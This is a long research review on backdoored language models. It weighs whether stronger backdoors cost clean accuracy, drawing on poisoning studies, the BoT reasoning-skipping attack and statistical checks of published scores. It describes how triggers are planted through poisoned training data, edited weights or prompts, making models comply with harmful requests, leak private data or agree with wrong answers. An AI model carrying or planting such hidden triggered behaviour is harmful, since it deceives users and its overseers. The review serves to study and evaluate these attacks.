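# The trade-off between utility and attack strength in backdoored language models

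## Backdoored language models and the two scores used to judge them

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by a calculation that uses millions or billions of stored numbers called weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a topic. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the closing report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call a backdoor a trojan and stress that it stays dormant during normal testing. The behaviour can be almost anything. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied models that complied with harmful requests when triggered, models that refused harmless ones,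 and models that refused to work until the user supplied a password.

### A model that agrees on cue

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tuned small open models on questions about capital cities, which often included the user's guess, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think it is Quito." The honest answer is Lima whatever the user guesses. In one eighth of the training examples, Khilar put a short, meaningless trigger phrase before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the guess, right or wrong. The trained model answers Lima to the plain question and Quito when the trigger precedes it. The training data also included decoy phrases, which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with the honest answer, so the model could not fit the data by agreeing whenever any phrase preceded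 the question.

Khilar scored the models on 96 prompts with the trigger phrase and 96 without it. The models followed the user's wrong guess on nearly every prompt that contained the phrase and answered about 88% of the others correctly, which Khilar reports as no change from before the poisoning.

So this backdoor causes no visible loss of accuracy. But with 96 prompts, chance alone moves accuracy by about three points, which could hide a real loss of two points. The prompts may not be independent either, since Khilar held out 24 capitals for testing and used four phrasings that contain a guess, which would make exactly 96. The models are also tiny by current standards, with about half a billion weights or fewer, and the task is artificial.

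### Where a backdoor can live, and who could put it there

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining sets the model's weights by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, much of it from the open web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, and Khilar's models got their backdoors at this stage. Preference training makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or another model, have rated above the alternatives. Safety training uses the same methods to make a model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

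Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed and the prompt guides its output. In-context examples are worked questions and answers in the prompt, and the model picks up the pattern from them without any training. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

A training-time backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries it. An attacker might plant one by slipping examples into the training data, by doing the training as a contractor, or by editing a model's weights and uploading the result for others to download. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted backdoors by tampering only with the code that computes the training error, without access to the data or the resulting model. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation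 to vet all the public datasets and third-party models it builds on.

An inference-time backdoor does not change the model's weights. It usually sits in a part of the prompt that the user never reads, as an instruction or a set of poisoned in-context examples. The attacker is therefore whoever writes that part, such as the builder of an app, the supplier of a ready-made prompt, or a service that relays queries between the user and the model. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can instead alter its internal states during the computation. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, covers four kinds of attack. Two of them (poisoned data and altered weights) produce training-time backdoors, and the other two (steering the model's internal states and hijacking its reasoning through the prompt) act at inference time.

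In the taxonomy of Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, attackers need some access to the data or the model to attack during training, while those who attack after deployment can change only the input. Attacks through the prompt also need little computing power, which *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives as a reason for the growing interest in attacks without fine-tuning. However, a backdoor in the prompt lasts only as long as the prompt does.

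### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The two-part test of a backdoor goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a customer paying an untrusted firm to train an image classifier. The firm's model had to reach the customer's required accuracy on held-out images, or the customer would reject it. It also had to give different answers from an honestly trained model whenever the trigger appeared.

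Researchers who study language models have kept both requirements and give each a score. A triggered query contains the trigger, and a clean query does not.

Attack success rate (ASR) = triggered test queries on which the model does what the attacker intended ÷ all triggered test queries

Clean accuracy = clean test queries that the backdoored model answers correctly ÷ all clean test queries

If the agreeing model followed all 96 wrong guesses, its attack success rate (ASR) would be 1.00. If it gave 84 right answers out of 96, its clean accuracy would be 0.88.

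The definition of clean accuracy depends on the experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the backdoor makes a model switch to another language, and clean accuracy is the share of clean outputs in which the model does *not* switch. This measures false activation, meaning backdoor behaviour without the trigger, so a model could score perfectly while writing worse answers than before. Clean accuracy is therefore only one measure of utility, which is how well the model serves ordinary users. A clean accuracy of 0.88 also cannot show whether the poison reduced utility unless it is compared with the score of a matched control, a model trained in the same way on the same data without the poison.

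### Why the two goals could compete, and why they need not

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the target answer. Suppose that a share ρ of the training examples carries the backdoor. This share is the poisoning ratio. The average loss over the whole training set then splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − ρ) · C(θ) + ρ · P(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, C for the average loss on the clean examples and P for the average loss on the poisoned ones. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) also model the poisoned dataset as a mixture of clean and backdoored data in these proportions. In Khilar's training data ρ is one eighth, so the clean loss has a weight of 0.875 and the poisoned loss 0.125. Mahmoud and colleagues put a separate multiplier on the poisoned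 loss, because an attacker who runs the training can strengthen the backdoor without adding examples.

The two terms would compete if the trigger were so common that every question about capitals contained it. The model would then see the same kind of prompt with two contradictory targets, an honest answer seven times out of eight and agreement once. It would minimize its loss by agreeing with probability 0.125 and answering honestly with probability 0.875. From there, each percentage point gained in attack success would mean one fewer percentage point of honest answers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make the general point that the two tasks conflict only on inputs that carry the trigger, so a trigger that occurs naturally must be rare among ordinary inputs if the model is to do well at both.

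A small model can face the same conflict if recognising the trigger takes up parameters that its ordinary task needs. Whatever the source of the conflict, if training always found the exact minimum of the sum, raising ρ could increase C or leave it unchanged but could never reduce it, because a larger ρ makes C count for less in the sum and P for more.

The attacker can avoid the trade-off if one setting of the weights makes both C and P as small as they can be, because that setting minimises their weighted sum for every ρ. A trigger that ordinary users never type keeps the two goals from contradicting each other, but the model still needs enough capacity to meet both. Gu and colleagues pictured two networks side by side, one doing the task and one detecting the trigger, with a last layer that chooses between their outputs. The attacker has to fit both into a single network. In *Excess Capacity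 and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved that this is possible for classifiers with enough spare capacity, which end up learning "two classifiers in one". The poisoned examples can then form a vanishing share of the data, as long as there are enough of them in absolute terms. They also proved that some learning problems allow no successful backdoor.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a one-neuron classifier exactly and finds that, when the poisoned share of the training data is small, the loss of clean accuracy grows only with the square of that share. Cutting the share tenfold therefore cuts the loss about a hundredfold. This happens because the poison shifts the decision boundary so that one class of clean inputs gains roughly as much accuracy as the other loses. However, using less poison requires a stronger trigger, which is easier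 to spot. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times stronger if the model's internal features are fixed, and about three times stronger if the model learns its features.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) held the poisoned share fixed and varied the strength of the trigger in the training data. As the trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose throughout, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell, so both scores improved together below the peak. Clean accuracy rose because a blatant trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit, which leaves the model freer to fit the clean ones. Both papers analyse simple classifiers and test them on images, so neither shows how much utility a language model loses as the attack gets stronger. They do show that the two-term loss does not by itself force a trade-off.

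### What a trade-off would look like

A chart with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical axis can show four hypothetical backdoored models, whose matched control has a clean accuracy of 0.88. A model with a strong attack and a large loss of clean accuracy (ASR 0.97, clean accuracy 0.70) is at the top left, and one with a strong attack and a small loss (0.97, 0.87) is at the top right. A model with a weak attack and a large loss (0.30, 0.70) is at the bottom left, and one with a weak attack and a small loss (0.30, 0.87) is at the bottom right.

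The top-right model shows that a strong backdoor need not ruin accuracy. It is just as strong as the top-left model and keeps seventeen more points of accuracy, so the top-left model's attack was poorly made. If nobody could build the top-right model, the best achievable models would lie along an edge from the top left to the bottom right, called the frontier, where an attacker could raise one score only by lowering the other. A trade-off is a claim about the shape of this frontier. The model that scores low on both measures is irrelevant to that claim, because no number of bad backdoors can show that good ones are impossible.

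Testing for a trade-off requires varying the strength of the attack and measuring both scores. Gu and colleagues did this in 2017 with a traffic-sign classifier, amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of up to 100. The attack got stronger, with accuracy on triggered signs falling from 61.6% to 30.8%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so there was a trade-off over the range tested. In the same paper, a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits showed no meaningful trade-off. It mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images while making slightly fewer errors on clean images than the classifier without the backdoor (0.48% against 0.50%).

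*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) compares poisoning ratios of 10%, 20% and 30% on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, for a backdoor that produces toxic output. Clean accuracy was highest at 10%, but the attack was weak for most of the triggers. At 20%, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 0.6 for three of the four trigger types, and clean accuracy was still reasonably high. Going to 30% added little to ASR and cut clean accuracy substantially. These three points look like a frontier with a bend at 20%, though they cover only one model and one behaviour. If the total number of examples is fixed, a higher poisoning ratio also means fewer clean examples, so part of the lost accuracy may come from that shortage rather than from the backdoor.

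## Three views of what a backdoor costs

Researchers interpret the evidence on this trade-off in three ways. Some hold that a stronger backdoor has to reduce the model's ordinary performance. Others think the loss is so small that an attacker can ignore it. A third group argues that attack success rate and clean accuracy, as usually reported, are not enough to determine which view is right.

### The case that strength has a price

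Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue most directly for a trade-off in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's reasoning. They write that an attacker has to balance performance on clean queries against success on triggered ones, and they describe a different difficulty for each way of planting the backdoor. The survey first came out in October 2025 (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and the revised version followed in July 2026.

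Hu and colleagues argue that training-time attacks can reach a high attack success rate (ASR), but often by altering the model's core behaviour. Their example is *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which makes reasoning models answer without thinking whenever a trigger appears. They say this teaches the model a habit of skipping intermediate reasoning steps, which weakens its reasoning in general and harms its answers to clean queries enough for someone to notice.

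Inference-time attacks have the opposite problem, because a few poisoned examples in the prompt must compete with everything the model learned in training, including its safety training. Hu and colleagues conclude that the effect is unstable or diluted, and that ASR is lower than for fine-tuning attacks. Here they cite *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which puts a false reasoning step into some of the worked examples in a prompt.

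The main reason to expect backdoor training to reduce utility is that teaching the model to give the attacker's answer after the trigger changes weights it also uses for clean queries. The size of the effect should depend on the behaviour. A backdoor that prints one fixed sentence requires little change to the model, while one that suppresses reasoning conflicts directly with what a reasoning model does on every other query. When Zhu and colleagues raised the poisoning ratio from 0.1 to 0.9 in one model, the attack got stronger and the model reasoned on fewer clean queries, as we would expect if attack strength trades off against utility.

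*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more indirect sign that the two behaviours are entangled. It describes backdoors in Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, and two defences against them. After CROW, which retrains the model, scores on a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU) were substantially below the baseline. After CleanGen, which leaves the weights alone and uses a second model to check the output, there was no such loss, and some scores rose. If removing a backdoor from the weights also removes knowledge, the two may be stored together. But retraining can also damage a model that has no backdoor, so the lower scores could come from the defence.

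Shared weights cannot explain the trade-off when the attack comes through the prompt. In that case, a pattern in a handful of examples competes with tendencies the model learned from an enormous corpus. Xiang and colleagues similarly write that overriding a coherent chain of reasoning is much harder than overriding a model's associations in a simple classification task. But their main experiments used arithmetic, common-sense questions and letter puzzles. There is no particular reason to expect safety training to make a model resist giving a wrong answer to a sum, so these experiments support the claim about knowledge but do not test the one about safety training.

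#### Three classes of attack

Hu and colleagues also sort attacks into three classes by what happens to the model's reasoning, and give a range of ASR for each:

- **Associative** attacks link the trigger directly to a behaviour, so that the model bypasses its reasoning. ASR is typically around 95%.
- **Passive** attacks plant a malicious rule or instruction, which the model follows as it reasons. ASR is typically 80% to 95%.
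- **Active** attacks plant flawed examples, from which the model generalises. ASR runs from 60% to 90%.

The associative and passive classes each include both training-time and inference-time backdoors, so the decline across the classes is not a decline from one kind to the other. In the associative class, one version of the BoT attack leaves the weights alone and adds a string of text to the prompt. The passive class includes both fine-tuned models and poisoned prompts. The bottom of the active range comes from five attacks that the survey's comparison table puts at over 60% or over 70%. These attacks inject errors into a chain of reasoning, supply an answer before the reasoning starts, recover knowledge that a model was supposed to have forgotten, or poison a store of documents. The table has no clean-accuracy figure for any of the five, so they cannot show a trade-off.

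Grouping the attacks in the same table by whether they act during training or at inference gives a fairer comparison. Of the ten training-time attacks with an ASR, five are over 95%, another three are over 90% and the other two are over 80%. Of the nine inference-time attacks with both an ASR and a clean-accuracy figure, one is over 95%, another six are over 90% and the other two are over 80%. Training-time attacks have a modest advantage, but it could easily come from differences in models, tasks and goals between the original studies.

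### The case that the cost is close to zero

The survey's table is also evidence against its argument. It lists the training-based BoT attack at over 95% ASR with a loss of clean accuracy under 2%, and BadChain at over 90% ASR with a negligible loss. Hu and colleagues first say that associative attacks such as BoT have little impact on ordinary use, but near the end they cite BoT as an attack that harms ordinary performance and BadChain as one whose effect is diluted. The table's figures support the view that BoT is the stronger attack, but not that it does noticeable harm or that BadChain is weak, and Hu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

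The rest of the table is similar. It covers 26 attacks and gives the loss in clean accuracy for 20 of them. All 20 losses are below 5%, and eleven are listed as "negligible".

However, these figures favor the attacks. According to the caption, each ASR is the approximate best that the original paper reported, and it may not come from the same model and setting as the paper's clean accuracy. A point on the frontier needs both scores from one model. The definitions also vary. For example, Zhu and colleagues count a clean query as a success if the model writes out its reasoning, even if the answer is wrong. The table therefore shows that researchers rarely report a large loss of utility, but it doesn't show that there is none.

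Experiments that strengthen an attack and measure the effect on clean performance provide better evidence. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports adding a term to the training loss to strengthen ten existing attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three small language models from 2018 and 2019. The attack success rate (ASR) rose significantly, especially when only 1% to 5% of the training examples carried the backdoor, while clean accuracy barely changed. The original attacks were therefore not on the frontier, since an attacker could strengthen them with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The models are classifiers and far smaller than current ones, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a large model that writes long answers would lose any utility.

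*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) covers newer models, including gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion weights. The backdoor makes an agent, a model that can use software tools, send out private data when certain words appear together. The attack success rate was above 94% in every configuration, and the models lost less than 1% of their score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following. A one-word trigger caused false activations on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, depending on the model. With four words, the rate fell to 0.1%. The attack success rate also rose as the trigger got longer. The drawback of a longer trigger is that the phrase is more conspicuous and less likely to turn up by chance.

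#### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The most ambitious evidence that a backdoor reduces utility only slightly comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

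The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

This bears on utility because, if the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays fixed while the corpus grows, those documents eventually contribute almost nothing to the training loss. A backdoor that needed 1% of a large model's corpus would displace a great deal of ordinary text, while 250 documents displace almost none. But the result measures how much poison an attack needs, and a small dose could in principle do more harm than its size suggests. Judging that harm depends on what Souly and colleagues measured on clean inputs, which differs between their experiments.

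In the main runs, they compared the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is and is very high for gibberish. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. The untriggered text was the baseline, so the test shows that the models still wrote coherently without the trigger, but not whether they knew less than models trained without the poison.

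A second set of experiments comes closer to measuring utility. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023, so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. The poison did not make the model switch languages on clean inputs, but the model reacted more often to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon fixed this. They then ran one poisoned model through eight standard benchmarks. Its scores differed from the original model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, and by about −0.04 on average.

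That is very close to zero, but the tested model had five poisoned training steps followed by 995 clean ones. In the same setup, clean training gradually weakened the backdoor. The benchmarks were therefore run after the attack had weakened somewhat, and they do not show how the model scored when the attack was strongest.

This evidence is also limited by the attack's durability, because a backdoor that barely lowers accuracy can still be hard to preserve. Souly and colleagues also trained poisoned Pythia models to reply in English even to German questions, as a stand-in for safety training, and ASR fell almost to zero. Hu and colleagues present competition with safety training as a weakness of backdoors in the prompt, but in this experiment later training overcame a backdoor stored in the weights.

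### The case that the two scores cannot decide

Both sides rely on ASR and clean accuracy. The objection to both is that these scores, as researchers usually report them, can hide a real cost or suggest one that does not exist. The lack of a matched control is the clearest problem, and the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues show how much it matters.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then compared one model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, with both the original model and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. Each score comes from 100 questions.

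| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless requests that sound harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The backdoored model scored 20 points lower on ARC-Easy than the original model, but 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without poison. A researcher who made only one of these comparisons would report either a large loss in utility or a large gain, depending on the baseline.

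Neither is a good estimate of what the backdoor did. Souly and colleagues think the poisoned model may have kept more ability because its training data were more varied. They also attribute part of the drop to the lack of multiple-choice questions in the fine-tuning data, which left the models with trouble answering with a letter. With 100 questions per test, the 25-point gap is too large to be chance, but the gaps on the other three tests could be partly or wholly noise. That includes the extra refusals on XSTest, the only result in the table where the poison might have made the model less useful.

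In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) make a general argument for such controls. They study image classifiers and focus mainly on the utility lost in removing a backdoor, but their method also shows the utility lost in planting one. For each poisoned model, they train a twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few for the backdoor to take hold. In eleven pairs with a poisoning ratio of 10%, the poisoned models began an average of 2.06 points below their twins. The backdoor therefore reduced utility in this setting, but the loss could not be seen from the poisoned models alone.

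The same experiments show how easily the effect of a training setting can be mistaken for a loss of accuracy caused by a backdoor. BackdoorBench, the image benchmark that Xu and colleagues examined, trains the models for three of its sixteen attacks on a schedule that never lowers the learning rate, the size of each training step. Correcting that setting raised the accuracy of one group of twins from 91.50% to 94.18%, although those models had no working backdoor. That 2.7-point gain is larger than most of the losses in the survey by Hu and colleagues. The sizes of these effects may not transfer to language models, because Xu and colleagues rest no claims on their brief check of them. Studies of language models still need twins, however, because these models are also sensitive to how developers train them. Xu and colleagues cite a language-model study by Bouger and colleagues (2026), which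 attributed a loss of capability to continued pretraining itself.

ASR also needs a control. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports the share of harmful answers to the same harmful requests with and without the trigger. For example, a model that complies with 90% of triggered requests has a precise and powerful backdoor if it refuses nearly all requests without the trigger. If it complies with 60% of those, the trigger adds only 30 points, and most of the apparent attack strength is a general loss of safety. Benchmarks of science questions would not detect that loss. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adds another check by running the same triggered inputs through a clean model, which shows how often the attacker's outcome occurs without a backdoor.

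A single success rate also hides partial success. A model might follow the attacker's instruction but make a mistake, or refuse in words that differ slightly from the expected sentence. Researchers choose whether to count these cases, and a strict rule can make a backdoor look weak even when the trigger has changed almost every answer.

This objection leaves open whether a trade-off exists. Missing controls could hide a loss of one or two points or create a false one, but they could hardly explain a consistent loss of thirty points relative to a clean model trained the same way.

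### Spare capacity, and whether a cost is necessary

Manoj and Blum use a precise measure of a classifier's spare capacity to prove that a classifier with enough of it can hold a backdoor. This result is more general than experiments, which can only show what particular attackers achieved.

In their setting, a learner sorts inputs into two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data. At least one rule available to the learner labels every input correctly, and the learner chooses whichever rule makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker knows the correct rule and the distribution of the data, and adds mislabelled training examples containing a trigger that does not change the correct label.

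The *memorisation capacity* is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the learner could label in any way while still agreeing with the correct rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1. Suppose the learner separates points in a room with a flat sheet, and all the ordinary points lie on a tabletop. The sheet crosses the table along a line, and tilting it around that line changes which points in the air fall on each side without relabelling anything on the table. A trigger that lifts a point off the table can therefore give it the wrong label without reducing accuracy on ordinary points. In general, if the ordinary data occupy s of the d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s.

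If the ordinary points fill a solid convex region and triggered points must also lie inside it, any movement of the sheet mislabels some ordinary points, so the capacity is zero.

Manoj and Blum proved that the dividing line is a capacity of one, counted over the inputs that a trigger can produce. At one or more, some trigger works however much clean data the learner has, and at zero no attack meets their conditions. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is of the order of

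(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the learner's set of rules is. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, which fits what Souly and colleagues found. But V generally grows with the size of a model, so this guarantee would ask for more poison in larger models, whereas the number they needed stayed nearly constant.

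The theorem identifies when a backdoor need not reduce clean accuracy, but not how large the reduction is when it can't be avoided. Manoj and Blum's definition counts an attack as successful only if some rule fits all the clean and all the poisoned training examples without error. This excludes an attacker who accepts some lost accuracy, or a trigger that works only half the time. Even when the capacity is zero, that attacker may still be able to achieve some attack success by giving up clean accuracy, which is the trade-off in dispute.

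Several of the assumptions also fail for language models. A prompt can have many good answers, so there is no single correct rule for a model to match perfectly. Developers do not train until the model makes the fewest possible errors on its data, and a model usually goes through several stages of training with different goals. Nobody has a practical way to measure how much a large language model can memorise. Models with billions of weights probably have room for a simple response to a rare phrase, but this is an inference from the theory and the experiments together. The theory also does not cover backdoors in the prompt, since it concerns what a learner takes from its training data.

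Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that, for some kinds of classifier and under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Such a backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because a test could detect the drop.

### The questions that separate the views

Part of the dispute is about training-time backdoors in general, and whether a model falls further behind a matched control on clean queries when an attacker strengthens the same backdoor in the same model. Those who expect a trade-off predict that the gap will widen, while those who expect almost no loss of utility predict that it will stay within measurement error.

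The harm to a model's ordinary performance may also depend on what the backdoor does. Because backdoored and ordinary behaviour share weights, there is more reason to expect harm from a backdoor that suppresses reasoning than from one that prints gibberish. Finding little harm from the second kind would therefore not show that the first does little harm. Tests must also check whether ordinary answers are correct, since a model can keep writing out its reasoning and still reason worse.

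The disagreement over prompt backdoors is more about attack strength than lost utility. One open question is whether the same malicious goal succeeds less often through a prompt than through fine-tuning, when the model and test questions are the same. Another is whether stronger safety training lowers the success rate for all goals or only for those that safety training opposes.

Finally, it is unclear how much of the evidence would hold up under better scoring. If counting partial successes, false activations and the behaviour of clean models reversed the ranking of the attacks, the arguments for and against a trade-off would both need new measurements.

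## Does training a model to skip reasoning on a trigger harm its ordinary answers?

BoT (Breaking of Thought) trains a reasoning model to answer without thinking whenever a trigger appears, and Hu and colleagues cite it as an attack that harms ordinary performance. Zhu and colleagues published it in February 2025 with tests on five open models. Later that year, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues retitled the paper *To Think or Not to Think* for a workshop, tested eight models and changed several of the numbers. Together, the two versions contain enough detail to check whether a BoT model gives worse answers without the trigger.

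### Teaching a model when not to think

A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace between special markers before giving a final answer. Zhu and colleagues started with questions that came with a full trace and an answer. They left some examples unchanged. In the others, they added the trigger to the question and deleted the trace from the response, keeping the empty markers and the original answer. BoT therefore never teaches a model a wrong answer, and the errors on triggered queries come from answering hard questions without reasoning through them first.

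Each model was trained in two ways to skip its reasoning when a question contained a trigger, which was either a natural-sounding phrase or a string of random tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model sees two responses to the same question, one with reasoning and one without, and learns to prefer the one with reasoning unless the question contains the trigger. Both methods train the model to keep reasoning when the trigger is absent, which is a reason to expect little harm to its ordinary answers.

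The February version covers DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with QwQ (32 billion) and Marco-o1 (7 billion). The attack worked on all five models, which date from late 2024 or January 2025 and are far behind current ones. After supervised fine-tuning with the natural phrase, R1-7B skipped its reasoning on 97.7% of triggered queries and QwQ on 94.7%. R1-7B wrote an average of 1,487 tokens without the trigger and 18 with it. DPO raised the attack success rate by about another three points on average.

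### A clean accuracy that ignores the answers

Zhu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of at least 96% in every setting and conclude that the attack preserves the models' original reasoning capabilities. But this score measures only whether the model writes out a reasoning trace on clean queries, so it can show whether the backdoor activates without its trigger but not whether the model's answers are correct.

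Zhu and colleagues kept the same definition in the workshop version, where the format score after supervised fine-tuning ranges from 96.4% to 100%. The main results in that version don't include answer accuracy for clean queries. The February version provides better evidence on ordinary answers because it reports scores on four benchmarks with and without the trigger.

The two benchmarks that matter most here are MATH-500, which has 500 competition-style problems, and AIME 2024, which has 30 much harder ones from an American mathematics exam. The table gives the percentage of clean queries that each model answered correctly before and after an attack that used the natural phrase as its trigger.

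| Model | MATH-500: before | Supervised | DPO | AIME: before | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 93.9 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 69.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 94.3 | 93.2 | 91.6 | 72.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Marco-o1 | 93.2 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| QwQ | 90.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 44.4 |

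R1-7B's accuracy barely changed. It gained slightly on MATH-500 and lost about two points on AIME, which is less than one problem is worth. QwQ lost 3.6 points on MATH-500 under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On AIME, it lost 16.7 points under supervised fine-tuning and 5.6 under DPO. R1-14B and R1-32B lost some accuracy on both tests. Marco-o1 lost 4.2 points on MATH-500 under supervised fine-tuning and 1.7 under DPO, but its AIME score did not change.

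The intended damage is far larger. With the trigger present, the supervised R1-7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 25.0%, 68 percentage points lower than without it, and QwQ's was 35.8%. The damage was also much greater on the hardest problems. When Zhu and colleagues sorted mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty, the trigger reduced R1-7B's accuracy by 3.2% in relative terms on the easiest level and by 82.7% on the hardest.

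If BoT also weakened reasoning on clean queries, accuracy should drop first on hard problems. The averages roughly fit this pattern. Across the five models and both training methods, average clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points on MGSM, a set of primary-school word problems, but fell by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.6 on AIME. None of the ten AIME scores in the table rose. However, average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test where these models also score poorly. Scores on it differ in steps of 1.8 points, which would fit a set of 56 problems, so most of the changes there are a single problem gained or lost.

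False activation can explain a little of the loss. If a model skips its reasoning on a small share of clean queries, its accuracy should fall by roughly that share times the accuracy that reasoning adds. The supervised QwQ model skipped its reasoning on 3.2% of clean queries, and reasoning added about 51 points to its MATH-500 accuracy, so false activation would lower that accuracy by about 1.6 points. On AIME, the same calculation gives a drop of less than one point. Most of QwQ's 16.7-point drop must therefore come from worse reasoning, chance, or a problem with the comparison.

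### How large a drop chance could produce

A standard error gives the typical size of the difference that chance would produce between two equally good models. For two models that each answer n questions once, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, and treating the two sets of answers as unrelated, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For QwQ on AIME, the standard error of the difference is √(0.50 × 0.50/30 + 0.333 × 0.667/30), or about 12.5 percentage points, so the 16.7-point drop is 1.3 standard errors. On MATH-500, the standard error is about 2.0 points, so the 3.6-point drop is 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they treat a difference as real, so neither result is convincing alone.

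Some of the scores seem to be averages over repeated runs, which would make them more precise. QwQ's 44.4% is impossible on a single run of 30 problems but fits 40 right answers out of 90, or three runs. If both AIME scores were averages of three runs and all 90 answers were independent, the standard error would fall from 12.5 to about 7.2 points, and the 16.7-point drop would be 2.3 standard errors. But a model that solves a problem once will usually solve it again, so three runs on 30 problems give less information than one run on 90 problems, and the true standard error lies somewhere between 7.2 and 12.5 points.

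Pairing the answers question by question could help more, because both models were tested on the same problems. A score of 50.0% is 15 problems out of 30, and 33.3% is 10. If the poisoned QwQ failed five problems that the original had solved and gained none, the paired standard error would be 6.8 points, and the drop would look real. If it failed ten and gained five others, the standard error would be 12.5 points, the same as without pairing, and the drop could easily be noise. Both cases produce the same published totals, so the totals can't show which one occurred.

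After supervised fine-tuning, the five models lost an average of 2.2 points on MATH-500, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the models are treated as independent. Under that assumption, this is good evidence of a small loss. On AIME, the average loss was 6.2 points with a standard error of about 5.3, which is consistent with no loss.

### Doubtful starting points

These calculations assume that both scores in each pair come from the same test procedure, but they seem not to. The "before" scores of QwQ and the three R1 models on MATH-500 and AIME are identical to those in DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, so Zhu and colleagues probably took them from there. Two of the AIME scores, 69.7% and 72.6%, are further evidence of this, because neither is possible on 30 problems for one run or for an average of three.

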